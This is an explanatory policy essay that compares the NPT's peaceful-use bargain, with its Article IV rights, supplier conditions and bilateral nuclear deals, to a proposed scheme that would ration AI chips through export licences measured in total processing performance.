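# The nuclear peaceful-use bargain as a model for tiered access to AI computing power

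## Background: the nuclear bargain and the scarcity of AI chips

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, is based on an exchange called the peaceful-use bargain. Most of its members give up nuclear weapons and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify that they comply. In return, they may run civilian nuclear industries, and members that have the technology agree to share it.

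In 2023 some academics, companies and political leaders, including the UN Secretary-General, proposed an "IAEA for AI". Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, added a counterpart to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which only countries that comply with international AI safeguards could import the most advanced chips. The proposal depends on chips being scarce. A finished AI model is a file that anyone can copy, but making one takes very large numbers of chips that only a few companies know how to build.

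### From "Atoms for Peace" to the treaty

The nuclear bargain began with an offer of nuclear material. In his *Atoms for Peace Speech*, US President Dwight Eisenhower (1953) told the UN General Assembly that the American monopoly on atomic weapons had ended several years earlier and that other states, "possibly all others", would eventually share the knowledge. He proposed that the main governments involved, including the Soviet Union, give part of their uranium and fissionable material to a new international agency. The agency would guard the material and allot it to medicine, agriculture and electricity generation in regions short of power.

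Eisenhower thought it a virtue of the plan that supply could begin before governments agreed on a worldwide system of inspection, a subject that caused "irritations and mutual suspicions". The treaty later put inspection before supply.

The United Nations unanimously approved the creation of the IAEA in October 1956, and the agency began work the following year, according to Milestone Documents' *Dwight D. Eisenhower*. Its statute gives it two tasks, which Belfield takes as a model for AI. It must spread the benefits of atomic energy and ensure, so far as it can, that its assistance does not serve any military purpose. The agency's early safeguards (the limits, records and checks meant to show that nobody has used civilian technology for weapons) applied only to research reactors and small power reactors. The NPT, which entered into force on 5 March 1970 according to IAEA's *Treaty on the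 Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1970), gave the agency a far larger job. The treaty's members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

### What the treaty requires

The text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the UN disarmament office's copy, sorts states into two classes by a date. A nuclear-weapon state is one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries meet that test: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and a country that tests a bomb later cannot move up. The main obligations are these:

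| Article | Whom it covers | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states | They may not transfer nuclear explosives, or control over them, to anyone, nor help a non-nuclear-weapon state to get them |
| II | Non-nuclear-weapon states | They may not receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear explosives, nor seek help in making them |
| III | Non-nuclear-weapon states, and all suppliers | Non-nuclear-weapon states accept IAEA safeguards; suppliers export nuclear material and specialised equipment to them only under safeguards |
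| IV | All members | They keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy and undertake to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of technology |
| VI | All members | They negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament |
| X | All members | They may withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised their supreme interests |

Article III makes the supply of nuclear material for peaceful use conditional on checks that a country is keeping its promise not to build weapons. Each non-nuclear-weapon state must conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA covering all the uranium, plutonium and similar material in its peaceful nuclear activities, whether imported or produced at home. No treaty member may supply such material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards cover the material. A government that refuses inspection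 therefore loses lawful supply from every member of the treaty. The safeguards must also avoid hampering a country's economic or technological development.

Article IV describes peaceful use as an "inalienable right" that members hold "without discrimination", but members still dispute how much it obliges suppliers to share.

The burdens are unequal. The five nuclear-weapon states keep their arsenals for the time being and have no duty to accept safeguards under Article III. In exchange, they owe civilian cooperation and a commitment to negotiate under Article VI, which sets no deadline. Under Article X, a state that withdraws must explain its reasons to the other members and the UN Security Council, but the article does not require it to return reactors, materials or know-how that it obtained as a member.

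### Compute, training and model weights

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) names three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms (the procedures that turn data into a working system) and computing power, or "compute". It takes skilled people to use all three. Compute comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. Many of these chips descend from graphics processors, which researchers began using to train AI systems around 2010 to 2012.

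Most current AI models are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by repeatedly passing data through the network, measuring the errors in its output and adjusting the weights slightly. Training the largest models occupies thousands of chips for months. Belfield puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, ten thousand times as many as the company's GPT-2 had taken four years earlier.

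When a trained model runs, its weights stay fixed, and the computer uses them to answer a question or carry out a task. One user's requests need far less compute than training does, although Sastry and colleagues observe that all users' requests together generally need many times as much. A country that obtains AI chips can use them to train its own models or to run models that somebody else has trained.

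Model weights are hard to withhold once they leave the developer's servers. Whether a company publishes them or a thief steals them, each new holder can make more copies at almost no cost. Algorithms are also hard to withhold. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Critics of the nuclear analogy object that AI is intangible software while uranium is a physical substance. Belfield agrees that a trained model is intangible, but replies that training one requires expensive equipment and a great deal of electricity. This answers the objection only for large training runs. Sastry and colleagues concede that controls on compute do little about small deployments, particularly where the weights are already available, and that some specialised models with dangerous abilities need little compute. A bargain over chips would therefore mostly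 affect who can train large models and who can run them for great numbers of users, and would have little effect on a small group with a downloaded model.

### Why suppliers can ration chips

A chip can do only so much work in a second, and the capacity one user takes up is unavailable to others. Whoever holds the chip can exclude everyone else from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Providers that rent out computing keep this control, because customers send instructions over a network to chips that stay in the provider's building. Chips can also be counted, and large numbers of them need big data centres with heavy power supplies and cooling, which are difficult to hide.

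The supply chain is what turns these physical facts into leverage. Sastry and colleagues trace it through a handful of companies:

- Nvidia, an American firm, designed over 90 per cent of the graphics processors sold for data centres.
- TSMC of Taiwan did about 90 per cent of the world's contract manufacturing of advanced chips in 2020, and Samsung of South Korea did the rest.
- ASML of the Netherlands was the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC uses to print the finest circuits. Those machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

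Measured by number of manufacturers, AI hardware is scarcer than nuclear equipment. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, keeps a control list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and weapons uses. Belfield reports that each good on this list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three.

The market shares date from 2020 to 2023 and may not last. Sastry and colleagues mention that some analysts think manufacturers could produce high-end chips without ASML's newest machines, though considerably less efficiently. They also note the risk that controlling compute gives excluded countries a reason to build their own supply chain. So the suppliers do have leverage, but they may weaken it by restricting access.

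### Export licences and the measurement of chips

Governments ration chips through export licences, which permit a seller to send a controlled item to a particular buyer or country. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which items need a licence. Its authority extends to many chips made in Taiwan, because US rules also cover certain foreign-made products that depend on American technology.

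A licensing rule needs a way to tell a powerful chip from an ordinary one. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) supplied it with a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum rate, in trillions per second, at which the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third, the calculation that dominates AI work. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count this calculation as two operations. The operations per second on a manufacturer's datasheet already include the doubling, so in practice one can multiply that figure by the bit length, the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies.

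The Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, serves as an example. NVIDIA's datasheet lists 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits for the more powerful version, the H100 SXM. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some calculations involving zeros. The US rule disregards the shortcut, and without it, as University of Tübingen's *H100* notes, the values are half as large. The arithmetic then runs as follows:

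| Format | Datasheet speed (trillions per second) | Speed without sparsity | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 3,958 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |
| 16-bit | 1,979 | 989.5 | 16 | 15,832 |
| 64-bit (tensor core) | 67 | 67 | 64 | 4,288 |

The first two rows agree because the H100 works half as fast when the numbers are twice as long. TPP includes bit length because otherwise a manufacturer could appear to double a chip's power by quoting a coarser format. Where formats give different results, the highest one counts, so the H100's TPP is about 15,800, more than three times the main threshold of 4,800 in the 2023 rule. A second threshold covers smaller chips with high performance for their size. It applies to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a "performance density" of at least 5.92 TPP per square millimetre. A chip with a TPP of exactly 1,600 reaches that density if its area is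 about 270 square millimetres or less.

Under the 2023 rule, an exporter needed a licence to send chips that crossed a threshold to countries in certain groups, but such exports were not banned outright. The Bureau of Industry and Security would presume approval for many of these destinations. It would presume denial for Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and for companies headquartered in any of them. The diffusion framework of January 2025, which the United States never enforced, would have widened the controls on chips and added new ones on the weights of certain advanced models.

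Export rules have continued to use TPP through these policy changes. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved some exports to China and Macau from presumed denial to case-by-case review, provided that the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and the exporter met other conditions. One condition limited memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its memory. TPP does not measure memory bandwidth, which also affects how well a chip runs AI models.

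TPP is also convenient for setting quantities because it can be summed across chips. A thousand H100s have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million, and a supplier could set a national allowance in TPP without naming specific products.

### The proposed exchange

Under a roughly equivalent bargain for AI, a state would agree to limits on how it develops and uses advanced AI and let others check its compliance. In return, supplier states would give it dependable access to AI chips, rented computing or models.

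Nearly every term of the exchange is still undecided. Its designers must first decide what the recipient state promises, and AI has no agreed equivalent of the nuclear explosives that Article II forbids. They must also decide whether an international agency, the supplier's own government or the companies that run the data centres will check the promise. The supplier must choose between selling chips, which are then held abroad, and renting out computing power that it can switch off. It must also decide which countries qualify and how much computing power each may have.

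## What Article IV promises and how suppliers apply it

Article IV has two paragraphs. The first protects each member's freedom to run its own civilian nuclear programme, and the second concerns help from other countries. Many disputes about the article arise because governments apply the strong language of the first paragraph to the second.

### The right to develop nuclear energy

Under paragraph 1, nothing in the treaty affects "the inalienable right of all the Parties" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. As Goodman explains in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* (2026), states already had this right as part of their sovereign authority over their own resources, and the paragraph confirms that they keep it when they join. Goodman worked on nuclear policy at the US State Department for 30 years and generally shares its outlook, but the treaty's wording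 supports his reading.

Article IV recognizes the right of all members to develop nuclear energy "without discrimination". The phrase describes the freedom to develop nuclear energy and does not mention sales, but developing countries often apply it to supply as well. Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann (2025), in *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses*, report that the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing states, claims a right of access to training, research and material support "without discrimination".

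Members must also exercise the right "in conformity with Articles I and II", which forbid spreading or acquiring nuclear explosives. The paragraph leaves out Article III, which requires inspection. But according to Sokolski (2010), in *Reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, the final statement of the 2000 Review Conference, one of the meetings members hold every five years, referred to conformity with all three articles.

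Article IV therefore does not protect a secret programme. In 2003 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had carried out undeclared nuclear activities, and the agency's board later found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Goodman takes the case to show that an activity's legality depends on Articles I, II and III, and that Article IV does not make an activity legal if it breaks them.

Article IV does not specify who decides whether a country's programme conforms. The IAEA reports on safeguards, but suppliers also make their own judgements. Ford (2005), a US State Department official, used his statement to that year's Review Conference, *NPT Article IV*, to tell suppliers to verify each potential client's intentions. He listed warning signs such as undeclared facilities, front companies and a programme that made little sense for civilian purposes. A supplier could thus refuse a sale on suspicion,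 before the IAEA had found any breach.

### The duty to share

Under paragraph 2, all members "undertake to facilitate" the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful use, and have the right to take part in it. Members "in a position to do so" must also help develop peaceful applications, especially in non-nuclear-weapon states and with consideration for poorer regions.

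These are legal obligations, but the paragraph sets no quantity or price and does not say which country must supply what. The negotiators deliberately left it vague. Goodman recounts that several countries proposed amendments to spell out rights to fuel-making technology and duties to supply nuclear fuel, but that the conference did not adopt them. The United States told the other negotiators that the undertaking would not override its export controls or intellectual property law, or compel anyone to sell.

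Ford relied on the same vagueness in a 2005 speech. He read "fullest possible" as acknowledging that cooperation may have limits, and concluded that the treaty obliges no supplier to provide a particular technology to a particular country. The negotiating history supports his reading better than the opposing one. A supplier that shared nothing with anyone would be harder to defend, but the United States has not claimed the right to do that. In the same speech, Ford cited agreements that allowed exports of reactors and fuel to 45 treaty members.

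Suppliers carry out the duty most regularly through the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which trains staff and buys equipment for uses such as cancer treatment, crop breeding and insect control. Goodman puts the agency's yearly spending on such assistance at $2.5 million in 1968 and $156 million in 2024. He estimates that the increase is about 50 per cent more than rising prices, population and IAEA membership can explain. Donors have also given extra money for projects in the treaty's member states, as a tangible benefit of joining.

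Technical cooperation does not pay for power stations, however. A single reactor project can cost tens of billions of dollars, and countries obtain reactors through agreements between governments and contracts between companies. The number of countries with nuclear power has grown from six in 1968 to 31, mostly through such deals. This growth does not show whether cooperation restrained weapons programmes.

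### Whether the right includes making nuclear fuel

The sharpest dispute concerns two technologies that can produce either reactor fuel or bomb material. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors generally use uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, while weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 per cent. Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel. The treaty mentions neither technology, and *International Nuclear Controls* (2021), a set of lecture notes, describes the "inalienable" right as largely undefined for such fuel-making.

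Iran and many non-aligned states read the right broadly. The newspaper Iran Daily argues that countries joined the treaty mainly for the access Article IV guaranteed, and that the United States and its partners then eroded the guarantee. It quotes Bertrand Goldschmidt, a former chairman of the IAEA board, on the early understanding of the treaty: "nuclear explosions were banned, and everything else was allowed." Governments that share this view object to the category of "sensitive" technology, which does not appear in the treaty, and argue that the "fullest possible exchange" should include the whole fuel cycle.

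The broad reading contains two claims. The first, that a compliant state may enrich uranium, is well founded. During the negotiations, the United States told other governments that the treaty would not prohibit enrichment under IAEA safeguards, and President Lyndon Johnson's administration repeated this to the US Senate in 1968. Goodman gives these statements particular weight because the United States and the Soviet Union jointly drafted the treaty. The amendments that the negotiators rejected are evidence against the second claim, that other countries must supply the technology.

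Ford argued that the treaty does not address whether compliant states have a right to the full fuel cycle, and that they have no right to receive the technology from others. He did not argue that the treaty bans enrichment. He presented a proposal by President George W. Bush to stop transfers of enrichment and reprocessing technology to any country without a full-scale, working plant for either. Under the proposal, countries that gave up both technologies would get a reliable supply of fuel at a reasonable cost.

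Ford maintained that the plan would not discriminate against compliant states, and said more than 170 treaty members had already decided they did not need these technologies. Yet it would have divided compliant states by whether they already had a plant. Sokolski lists Australia, Canada, South Africa, Jordan, Iran and Argentina among those unwilling to give up the option. Australia and Canada are close American allies, so weapons ambitions alone cannot explain the resistance.

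Sokolski himself defends a narrower right. He argues that the treaty should not protect an activity as peaceful if no one can safeguard it effectively. Inspectors cannot always detect the diversion of enriched uranium or plutonium early enough to stop a country from making a bomb. He finds a precedent in Article V, which promised to share the benefits of "peaceful" nuclear explosions for jobs such as digging canals. No country ever applied for the service, because cleaning up the fallout made it uneconomic, and governments came to regard any nuclear explosion as a weapons test.

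The precedent is imperfect because Article V lapsed for lack of demand, whereas several countries want to enrich uranium and some do so commercially. Sokolski acknowledges that Japan, Germany, Brazil, Iran and the United States, among others, interpret the right more broadly than he does. His reading is best understood as a proposal to change how members apply the treaty. France's position is nearer the middle. Maletta and colleagues report that France has limited the right of access to non-sensitive items but has suggested that suppliers relax unduly strict rules on those items.

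### Conditions that suppliers added

Article III requires safeguards on nuclear exports. Suppliers have added their own conditions through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which they formed in 1974 after India tested a nuclear device. The group published its first guidelines in 1977 and now has 48 member governments. The guidelines are not legally binding, but members apply them through their own export licences.

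In 1992, the Nuclear Suppliers Group made "full-scope safeguards" a general condition of supply, which meant that a non-nuclear-weapon state had to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. Until then, a supplier could sell a reactor to a country outside the treaty if safeguards covered that reactor and its fuel, even if the buyer ran a weapons programme elsewhere. Treaty members already accepted full-scope safeguards under Article III, so the rule mainly affected India, Israel and Pakistan, which had stayed outside. It also made treaty membership more valuable, because staying outside no longer let a country buy reactors while keeping its other nuclear material free of safeguards.

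The group tightened its rules for enrichment and reprocessing in 2011. The IAEA had already strengthened inspections through the Additional Protocol, finalised in 1997 after secret programmes in Iraq and North Korea exposed gaps in ordinary safeguards. Ordinary inspections take place where a country has nuclear material. The protocol also gives inspectors access to sites without material, such as uranium mines and factories that make centrifuges (the machines used for enrichment), and lets them follow up signs of undeclared work. The treaty does not require states to adopt the protocol, but 144 states and Euratom, the European atomic energy body, have ratified it, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), a US advocacy group.

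Under the 2011 criteria, a supplier should authorise enrichment or reprocessing exports only if the buyer has an Additional Protocol in force or, until then, applies other suitable safeguards approved by the IAEA board. These may include a regional system of accounting for nuclear material. This alternative suits Argentina and Brazil, which had no Additional Protocol but already ran such a system jointly.

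Developing countries complain that such rules infringe Article IV. China, itself a member of the suppliers' group, submitted UN General Assembly resolutions on access to technology for peaceful uses, which passed in 2021, 2022 and 2024 with growing support. The suppliers reply that predictable conditions give them the confidence to trade. Goodman finds little empirical evidence that the controls have infringed anyone's rights. That may be true of the amount of trade, but it does not address the complaint about who makes the rules, which 48 governments set for buyers across a treaty with 191 members.

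### A US agreement in detail: the United Arab Emirates

The United States adds its own conditions by law. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act requires a cooperation agreement with a country, known as a 123 agreement, before major civilian nuclear exports can go there. The United States has 26 of these agreements, covering 50 countries, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Two Senate Democrats push last-ditch effort to block Saudi nuclear deal* (2026).

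The law sets nine criteria. Among other things, the partner must:

- keep safeguards on supplied material and equipment permanently, and use none of it for military purposes;
- accept full-scope safeguards, if it is a non-nuclear-weapon state;
- obtain US consent before passing supplied material to another country, or before enriching or reprocessing it;
- return supplied items on request if it explodes a nuclear device or violates its IAEA safeguards agreement.

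The president may exempt an agreement from a criterion, but Congress must then vote to approve it. An agreement that meets all nine takes effect after a 90-day review unless Congress blocks it. The law does not require a partner to adopt the Additional Protocol or to give up making its own fuel, so these remain matters for negotiation. Washington has settled them differently for different partners:

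| | United Arab Emirates (2009) | India (2008) | Saudi Arabia (signed 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT member | Yes | No | Yes |
| IAEA safeguards | All nuclear material | Facilities that India designated as civilian | All nuclear material, with extra checks at sites of US cooperation |
| Additional Protocol | Yes | A weaker version | No |
| Enrichment and reprocessing | Renounced both | Renounced neither | Enrichment possible after a joint study |

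The United Arab Emirates (UAE) was already a treaty member when it made its 2009 agreement with the United States, and it accepted more conditions than Section 123 required. It permanently renounced enrichment and reprocessing, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), and signed an Additional Protocol in 2009, according to Middle East Eye. Members of Congress call this combination the "gold standard".

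The UAE kept its right under Article IV but promised a supplier that it would not use part of that right, and in return gained access to the supplier's nuclear trade. A country can therefore keep a general treaty right while agreeing in a separate contract to limit how it uses that right in exchange for other benefits.

The UAE also protected itself in case a neighbour later obtained better terms. An agreed minute to the 2009 agreement provides that its terms shall be no less favourable than those the United States gives any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. If a neighbour gets a better deal, the UAE may ask for the details and for talks on amending its agreement to restore equality. A concession to one country can therefore lead to new talks on a settled agreement with another, although the clause does not change the agreement automatically.

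### India's exemption

India never joined the treaty, and it tested nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998. Sokolski notes that it had also broken promises not to misuse earlier civilian aid from the United States and Canada. The 1992 rule should have kept India out of most nuclear trade as long as it refused full-scope safeguards.

The United States nevertheless began negotiating a cooperation agreement with India in 2005. Congress passed a law in 2006 to allow it, and in September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the full-scope rule. India agreed to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, place the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. It kept its weapons and the facilities that supported them. India also signed an Additional Protocol, though critics regard it as a weak version of the standard text.

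The arrangement brought more Indian facilities under inspection, but it weakened the rule that linked trade to treaty membership. Countries such as the UAE had renounced nuclear weapons to qualify for cooperation, and India now qualified without doing so. Pakistan, Israel and North Korea asked for similar treatment. The United States also gained little commercially. The Bush administration had predicted reactor sales, but the Arms Control Association reports that no US company has sold India a reactor since 2008.

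### Saudi Arabia and the terms given to neighbours

Saudi Arabia is a treaty member, and the agreement it signed with the United States in July 2026 has different terms from the UAE's. The 30-year deal provides for a two-year joint study of enrichment. If both governments then agree in writing, a Saudi plant using American technology could enrich uranium up to 5 per cent, or up to 20 per cent after a second study. Enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Davenport (2026), in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, notes that the United States has never supplied enrichment technology under such an agreement. One option is for Americans to build and run the plant so that Saudi staff have no direct access to the technology.

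The agreement also replaces the Additional Protocol with a bilateral safeguards arrangement. The IAEA would carry out the inspections, but only at places where the two countries cooperate, so uranium mining that Saudi Arabia conducted alone would apparently not be covered. Inspectors would give 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they were already on site. The Arms Control Association finds that the arrangement gives them no clear right to visit undeclared sites, which is the main purpose of the protocol. The omission matters more because Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran built a bomb, his country would do the same "as soon as possible".

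The Arms Control Association treats the deal as a departure from the 2011 criteria. The U.S. administration might answer that the IAEA board must approve the bilateral arrangement, which could bring it within the alternative the criteria allow, but its unclassified assessment to Congress does not discuss the point.

Supporters of the deal argue that if the United States refuses, Russia or China will supply Saudi Arabia with fewer safeguards. The Arms Control Association doubts this, because both belong to the suppliers' group and neither has sold the kingdom enrichment technology so far. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* emphasizes other benefits: more American exports and jobs, and a closer strategic partnership.

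In early December 2026, the US-Saudi nuclear agreement was not yet in force. The 90-day review was due to end on 13 December according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, or on 14 December according to The Times of Israel's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces US Senate vote amid Republican concerns*. Democratic senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey were preparing a Senate vote to block the deal, but both chambers had to reject it. Jewish Insider's *Merkley, Markey move to force vote on Saudi nuclear deal* (2026) reported Merkley as saying that the House could not vote in time.

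After the review, the two governments must still exchange diplomatic letters before the agreement takes effect. President Donald Trump has said the agreement depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, but the text contains no such condition. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) adds that the Congress taking office in January, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, could make the deal hard to implement.

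Markey warned that other governments would demand the same terms: "The UAE will accept nothing less." He also named Iran, Egypt and Turkey. His forecast may prove exaggerated, but the UAE, at least, has a clause that lets it ask for the same terms. Because the United States decides on fuel-making case by case, each agreement becomes a precedent for the next buyer.

### What the 2026 Review Conference failed to settle

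Treaty members had a chance to restate their common position on peaceful use at the Review Conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026. Before the conference, Goodman advised them to concentrate on practical help and avoid debating rights in the abstract, which he called "both bitter and pointless". He thought they could agree on the right to peaceful use only by quoting the treaty without elaboration.

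The conference was the third in a row to close without an agreed document. Its final draft had a section on peaceful uses and, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome*, would have reaffirmed members' core commitments. The conference president never put the draft forward for adoption.

The deadlock was chiefly over Iran. The draft stated that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons", and the US delegation insisted on keeping that statement, according to diplomats who spoke to Flatoff and Kimball for *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Iran rejected the statement and also objected that the draft no longer condemned US and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear facilities. The draft did keep broader language on attacks against peaceful nuclear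 facilities, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

This dispute was about peaceful use, although no one proposed rewriting Article IV. Iran wanted protection for facilities under inspection, while the United States argued that Iran had lost trust by breaking the rules. The treaty's obligations remain in force, but members have not agreed on a new interpretation of them, and the next Review Conference is not due until 2031.

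### Which parts an AI bargain could keep

The nuclear arrangement combines a treaty right, a duty to share, supplier discretion and independent verification. An AI bargain could include some of these without the others.

The right in Article IV limits the treaty's own prohibitions. Members needed an assurance that the ban on nuclear weapons would not extend to power stations. An AI agreement that prohibited certain kinds of training or use would need a similar assurance that all others remained permitted. A right to develop AI would add little to an agreement that only offered chips in exchange for good conduct, because the recipient would not have given up any freedom that needed protecting.

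A duty to share would help recipients more if it specified quantities. Nuclear suppliers refused to commit to quantities in the 1960s, so recipients could invoke the duty but not use it to obtain any specific item. Chip suppliers would have the same reason to refuse, because a fixed entitlement would stop them from turning away a customer they no longer trusted.

Discretion let nuclear suppliers respond to new dangers without amending the treaty, which Sokolski considers practically impossible. They tightened the rules in 1992 and 2011 by agreement among themselves. Discretion also let them exempt India and let the United States offer Saudi Arabia terms that the UAE had forgone. An AI bargain could limit such unequal treatment by requiring equal terms for similar countries, but a supplier would then have to extend any concession it made to one country to others like it.

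Governments have been less willing to drop independent inspection than any other part of the nuclear bargain. Even the bilateral US-Saudi agreement leaves the additional inspections to the IAEA. The agency can do this work because it already has inspectors, legal authority and a definition of the material it must count. AI chips can be measured in total processing performance (TPP), but no comparable agency exists to count them or check how their owners use them.

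## What the nuclear record shows about trading access for restraint

An AI bargain modelled on the NPT would rely on the assumption that the offer of civilian technology helped persuade countries to do without nuclear weapons. It is also plausible that this technology made countries more likely to seek them, because a country that receives reactors and training acquires some of the skills that a weapons programme needs. Political scientists have tested both ideas by comparing which countries received help with which later sought a bomb. Their results differ, partly because they counted different kinds of help.

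### Evidence that assistance spreads weapons

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, collected more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely than others to start a weapons programme and to complete a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. A government with trained staff and some equipment can expect a weapons programme to cost less, so a smaller threat may make the attempt seem worthwhile.

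Fuhrmann found the pattern even for help that suppliers thought harmless, such as training scientists or providing research and power reactors. He added short case studies of India and Pakistan, concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist, and urged the United States and other major suppliers to reconsider their exports. However, he measured assistance by signed agreements, which do not show how much help arrived. More than 20 countries in his data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor.

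Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded to Fuhrmann's article in a published exchange, *Correspondence*. Kroenig had already developed a narrower account of the danger, based on what he called sensitive nuclear assistance. The Wilson Center's *Book Discussion* of his work defines this as state-sponsored transfers of weapon designs, weapons-grade material or facilities for making nuclear fuel. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, used new data on these transfers and found that they were an important factor in which countries obtained nuclear weapons.

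*Exporting the Bomb* (2010), Kroenig's essay for the Cato Institute, uses France and Israel as its main example. France gave Israel sensitive assistance from 1959 to 1965, and Israel is widely believed to have built its first weapon by 1967. France was helping Israel towards a bomb, so this was hardly a peaceful-use bargain. Kroenig's results are good evidence about the danger of particular goods, but they cannot show what happens when a supplier shares less dangerous technology in return for inspections.

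Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, examined the IAEA's technical cooperation programme. They found that countries that received the agency's help with the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from uranium mining to the handling of used fuel, were more likely to engage in weapons activity. This finding does not extend to the programme's work on cancer treatment or crop breeding.

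### Evidence on power reactors

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, studied countries that were building or running power reactors. He left out research reactors and agreements that produced no construction. He took the start dates of weapons programmes from the political scientist Christopher Way, who counts a country as pursuing weapons once it takes an important step, such as a cabinet-level decision. Each observation is one country in one year between 1954 and 2000. Miller compared a country's reactors in one year with its weapons activity in the next, to reduce the chance of mistaking a consequence of a weapons programme for its cause.

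| Countries compared | Observations | Chance of starting a weapons programme in a year |
|---|---|---|
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% |

The last two rows are weak evidence that reactors lead to bombs. The risk is about two and a half times as high in countries with a reactor finished or on the way, but 0.51 per cent of 780 is only four weapons programmes. If reactors made no difference, a gap this large would still occur by chance about one time in ten.

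Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrialised, which makes a bomb easier to build with or without a reactor. After Miller allowed for this, having a reactor finished or under construction raised the odds of starting a weapons programme by about 40 per cent, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In the same model, industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. Miller ran nine models using three measures of nuclear energy. None showed a statistically clear effect of nuclear energy, and in seven the estimated odds were slightly lower for countries that had it.

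The order of events is also evidence against a simple path from reactors to bombs. Ten countries had a nuclear energy programme while they pursued weapons, but in five of them the energy programme began after the weapons programme. Of the other five, only Argentina had a working power reactor before it began pursuing weapons, and scholars dispute whether Argentina ever wanted a bomb.

Miller then asked whether an energy programme helped countries that sought nuclear weapons to obtain them. Four of the nine countries that sought weapons alongside an energy programme obtained them, compared with three of the eight that had no energy programme. The result depends heavily on how North Korea is classified. An international consortium briefly worked on a power reactor there in the early 2000s, and counting the country as having an energy programme changes the rates to five in ten and two in seven.

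Miller acknowledges that weapons programmes are too rare for his tests to detect modest effects. His results make a large effect of power reactors unlikely, but they don't rule out a small one in either direction.

### How reactors might restrain a government

Reactors give a country technical skills but have had little effect on the spread of weapons. Miller argued that this is because they also make a weapons programme easier to notice and more expensive to continue. A country with a power programme buys foreign equipment, employs known scientists and usually accepts inspectors, all of which intelligence agencies can watch. Sanctions could also cut off its fuel supply.

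To test the idea about detection, he used 60 declassified US intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were pursuing weapons. American analysts underestimated the programme in 14.8 per cent of assessments where the country had a power reactor finished or under construction, and in 51.5 per cent where it had none. They overestimated it in 48.1 per cent of assessments with a reactor and 15.2 per cent without. That leaves 37 per cent correct with reactors and 33 per cent without, so reactors made analysts more suspicious but not much more accurate. The sample is also weak, because governments choose which assessments to declassify and several assessments of one country are not independent evidence.

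Some governments escaped notice by avoiding power reactors. In 1983 the Central Intelligence Agency found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and thought a future one would depend on a foreign supplier providing a large reactor. Iraq instead acquired enrichment technology, largely in secret, and was probably only a few years from a basic weapon when the Gulf War of 1990–91 led to its programme being dismantled.

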